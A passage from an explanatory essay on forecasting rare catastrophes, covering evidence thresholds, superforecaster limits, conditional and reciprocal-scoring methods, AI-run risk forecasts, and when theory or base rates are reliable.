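A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, has a logarithm of about 3.0. Reaching it therefore takes about 3.0/0.0141, or roughly 210 independent questions on average. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts that differ tenfold:

| True rate | Rival forecast | Questions needed on average |
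|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4 |
| 10% | 1% | 21 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 210 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2,100 |

If the lower forecast of 0.1 percent is right, the average rises from 210 to about 440. The questions must also be independent, and two hundred questions about AI in the same year could all depend on whether one new training method works.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on much easier questions. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the tournaments deliberately used events with a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. They were replying to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had argued that nothing about extreme risks can be learned from such contests. Tetlock and colleagues agree that their methods should help less as events become rarer, with the benefit falling toward zero, but nobody knows how quickly. They object that Taleb's alternative, taking precautions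 against any risk of systemic ruin, also relies on probabilities, because without them anyone with a frightening story could veto a technology.

Their own illustrative figures show how hard rare events are to forecast, even for skilled people. A superforecaster who warns of half the events that will happen also warns of 16 percent of those that won't. For an ordinary forecaster who also catches half, the figure is 31 percent. If 10 out of 1,000 possible disasters are going to happen, each forecaster gives 5 correct warnings, but the superforecaster gives about 158 false ones and the ordinary forecaster about 307. The superforecaster is clearly better, but nearly all of both forecasters' warnings are wrong. Whether the warnings are worth heeding depends on what a precaution costs.

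### Substitutes for waiting

Forecasters can score themselves sooner on intermediate questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by next year. This works only if the answers bear on the catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) says good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find, and the tournament's results support this. The superforecasters' errors about mathematics tests are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did. Those errors are much weaker evidence about whether people could control it, the question on which the superforecasters were most optimistic.

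Conditional forecasts can connect a long-term risk to a question that will be answered soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four AI models estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity. In September 2026 their median estimate was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030. They also forecast how capable the best AI model would be six months later. Assuming progress near the top of the range they forecast, they raised their estimate of the risk by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67 percent. By March 2027 forecasters will know how capable the best model is and can update the risk estimate. But the factor of 1.42 is still a judgment that nobody can score until catastrophes have happened or failed to happen many times.

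People can easily misread conditional forecasts as claims about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government mandates them, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. Alexander reports that FRI is testing how well AI forecasters understand causes with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

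A third substitute is reciprocal scoring, the tournament's method of rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices less than a month ahead. They told one group it would be scored against the real outcomes, a second that it would be scored against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that its accuracy would not be scored. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

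This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but it doesn't show that the panel will be right about a question with no answer yet. Karger and colleagues point out that if all the forecasters expect the others to give a lazy answer, each does best by giving it too. They suggest recruiting forecasters with strong records and making them explain their reasoning. That discourages laziness but doesn't correct a mistake the whole panel shares. In the summer of 2026, a forecaster who privately gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year would have earned the best score by answering 5 percent.

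### When to prefer each approach

Of the conditions for trusting a theory, short extrapolation has the most evidence behind it. Across many thousands of forecasts, researchers have found that both weather and Covid-19 forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. Distance from known conditions also matters. A physics-based model can forecast a heat record a degree above the old one, but scientists using the same equations disagree about whether an ocean current will collapse in a much warmer world.

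Forecasts from theory also tend to be better when people have tested the theory's parts separately. Weather models rest on laws that laboratories have checked for centuries, and Molina and Rowland could rely on measured reactions. The Reactor Safety Study, which drew on failure records for pumps and valves, also came fairly close. The evidence is fairly good, but it comes from a handful of cases, and the ozone hole shows that a theory can be missing a part even when all the parts it includes are sound.

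A wide safety margin protects a forecast against some of those omissions, as it did for the physicists who ruled out atmospheric ignition but misjudged the bomb's yield. The support for this condition is mostly arithmetic, since nobody has collected a large set of bounding arguments and counted how many failed.

Theories should also do better where nobody reacts to the forecast. Governments, voters and people avoiding infection change their behavior in response to forecasts, while storms don't. This would explain why physics works so well for weather and why political theories did so badly in Tetlock's study. It remains a conjecture, because politics also has worse data and less precise theories than meteorology, and no study has separated these causes. If it is right, theory is particularly poorly suited to forecasting AI takeover, since both people and AI systems could adapt.

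Base rates work best when there are many finished cases of the same kind, especially if many small mishaps determine the outcome. Construction projects provide strong evidence of this. Base rates work badly when the process that produced the cases has changed, as the forecasts of AI progress show. They are also of little use when the result depends on one unknown quantity, such as the incubation period of variant CJD, although in that case theory was no better until more data arrived.

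The largest conjecture is that any of these conditions apply to events that have never happened. Researchers could compare the methods only where outcomes were common enough to score. The closest they have come to a test on unprecedented events used record temperatures that exceeded the previous records by a few degrees.
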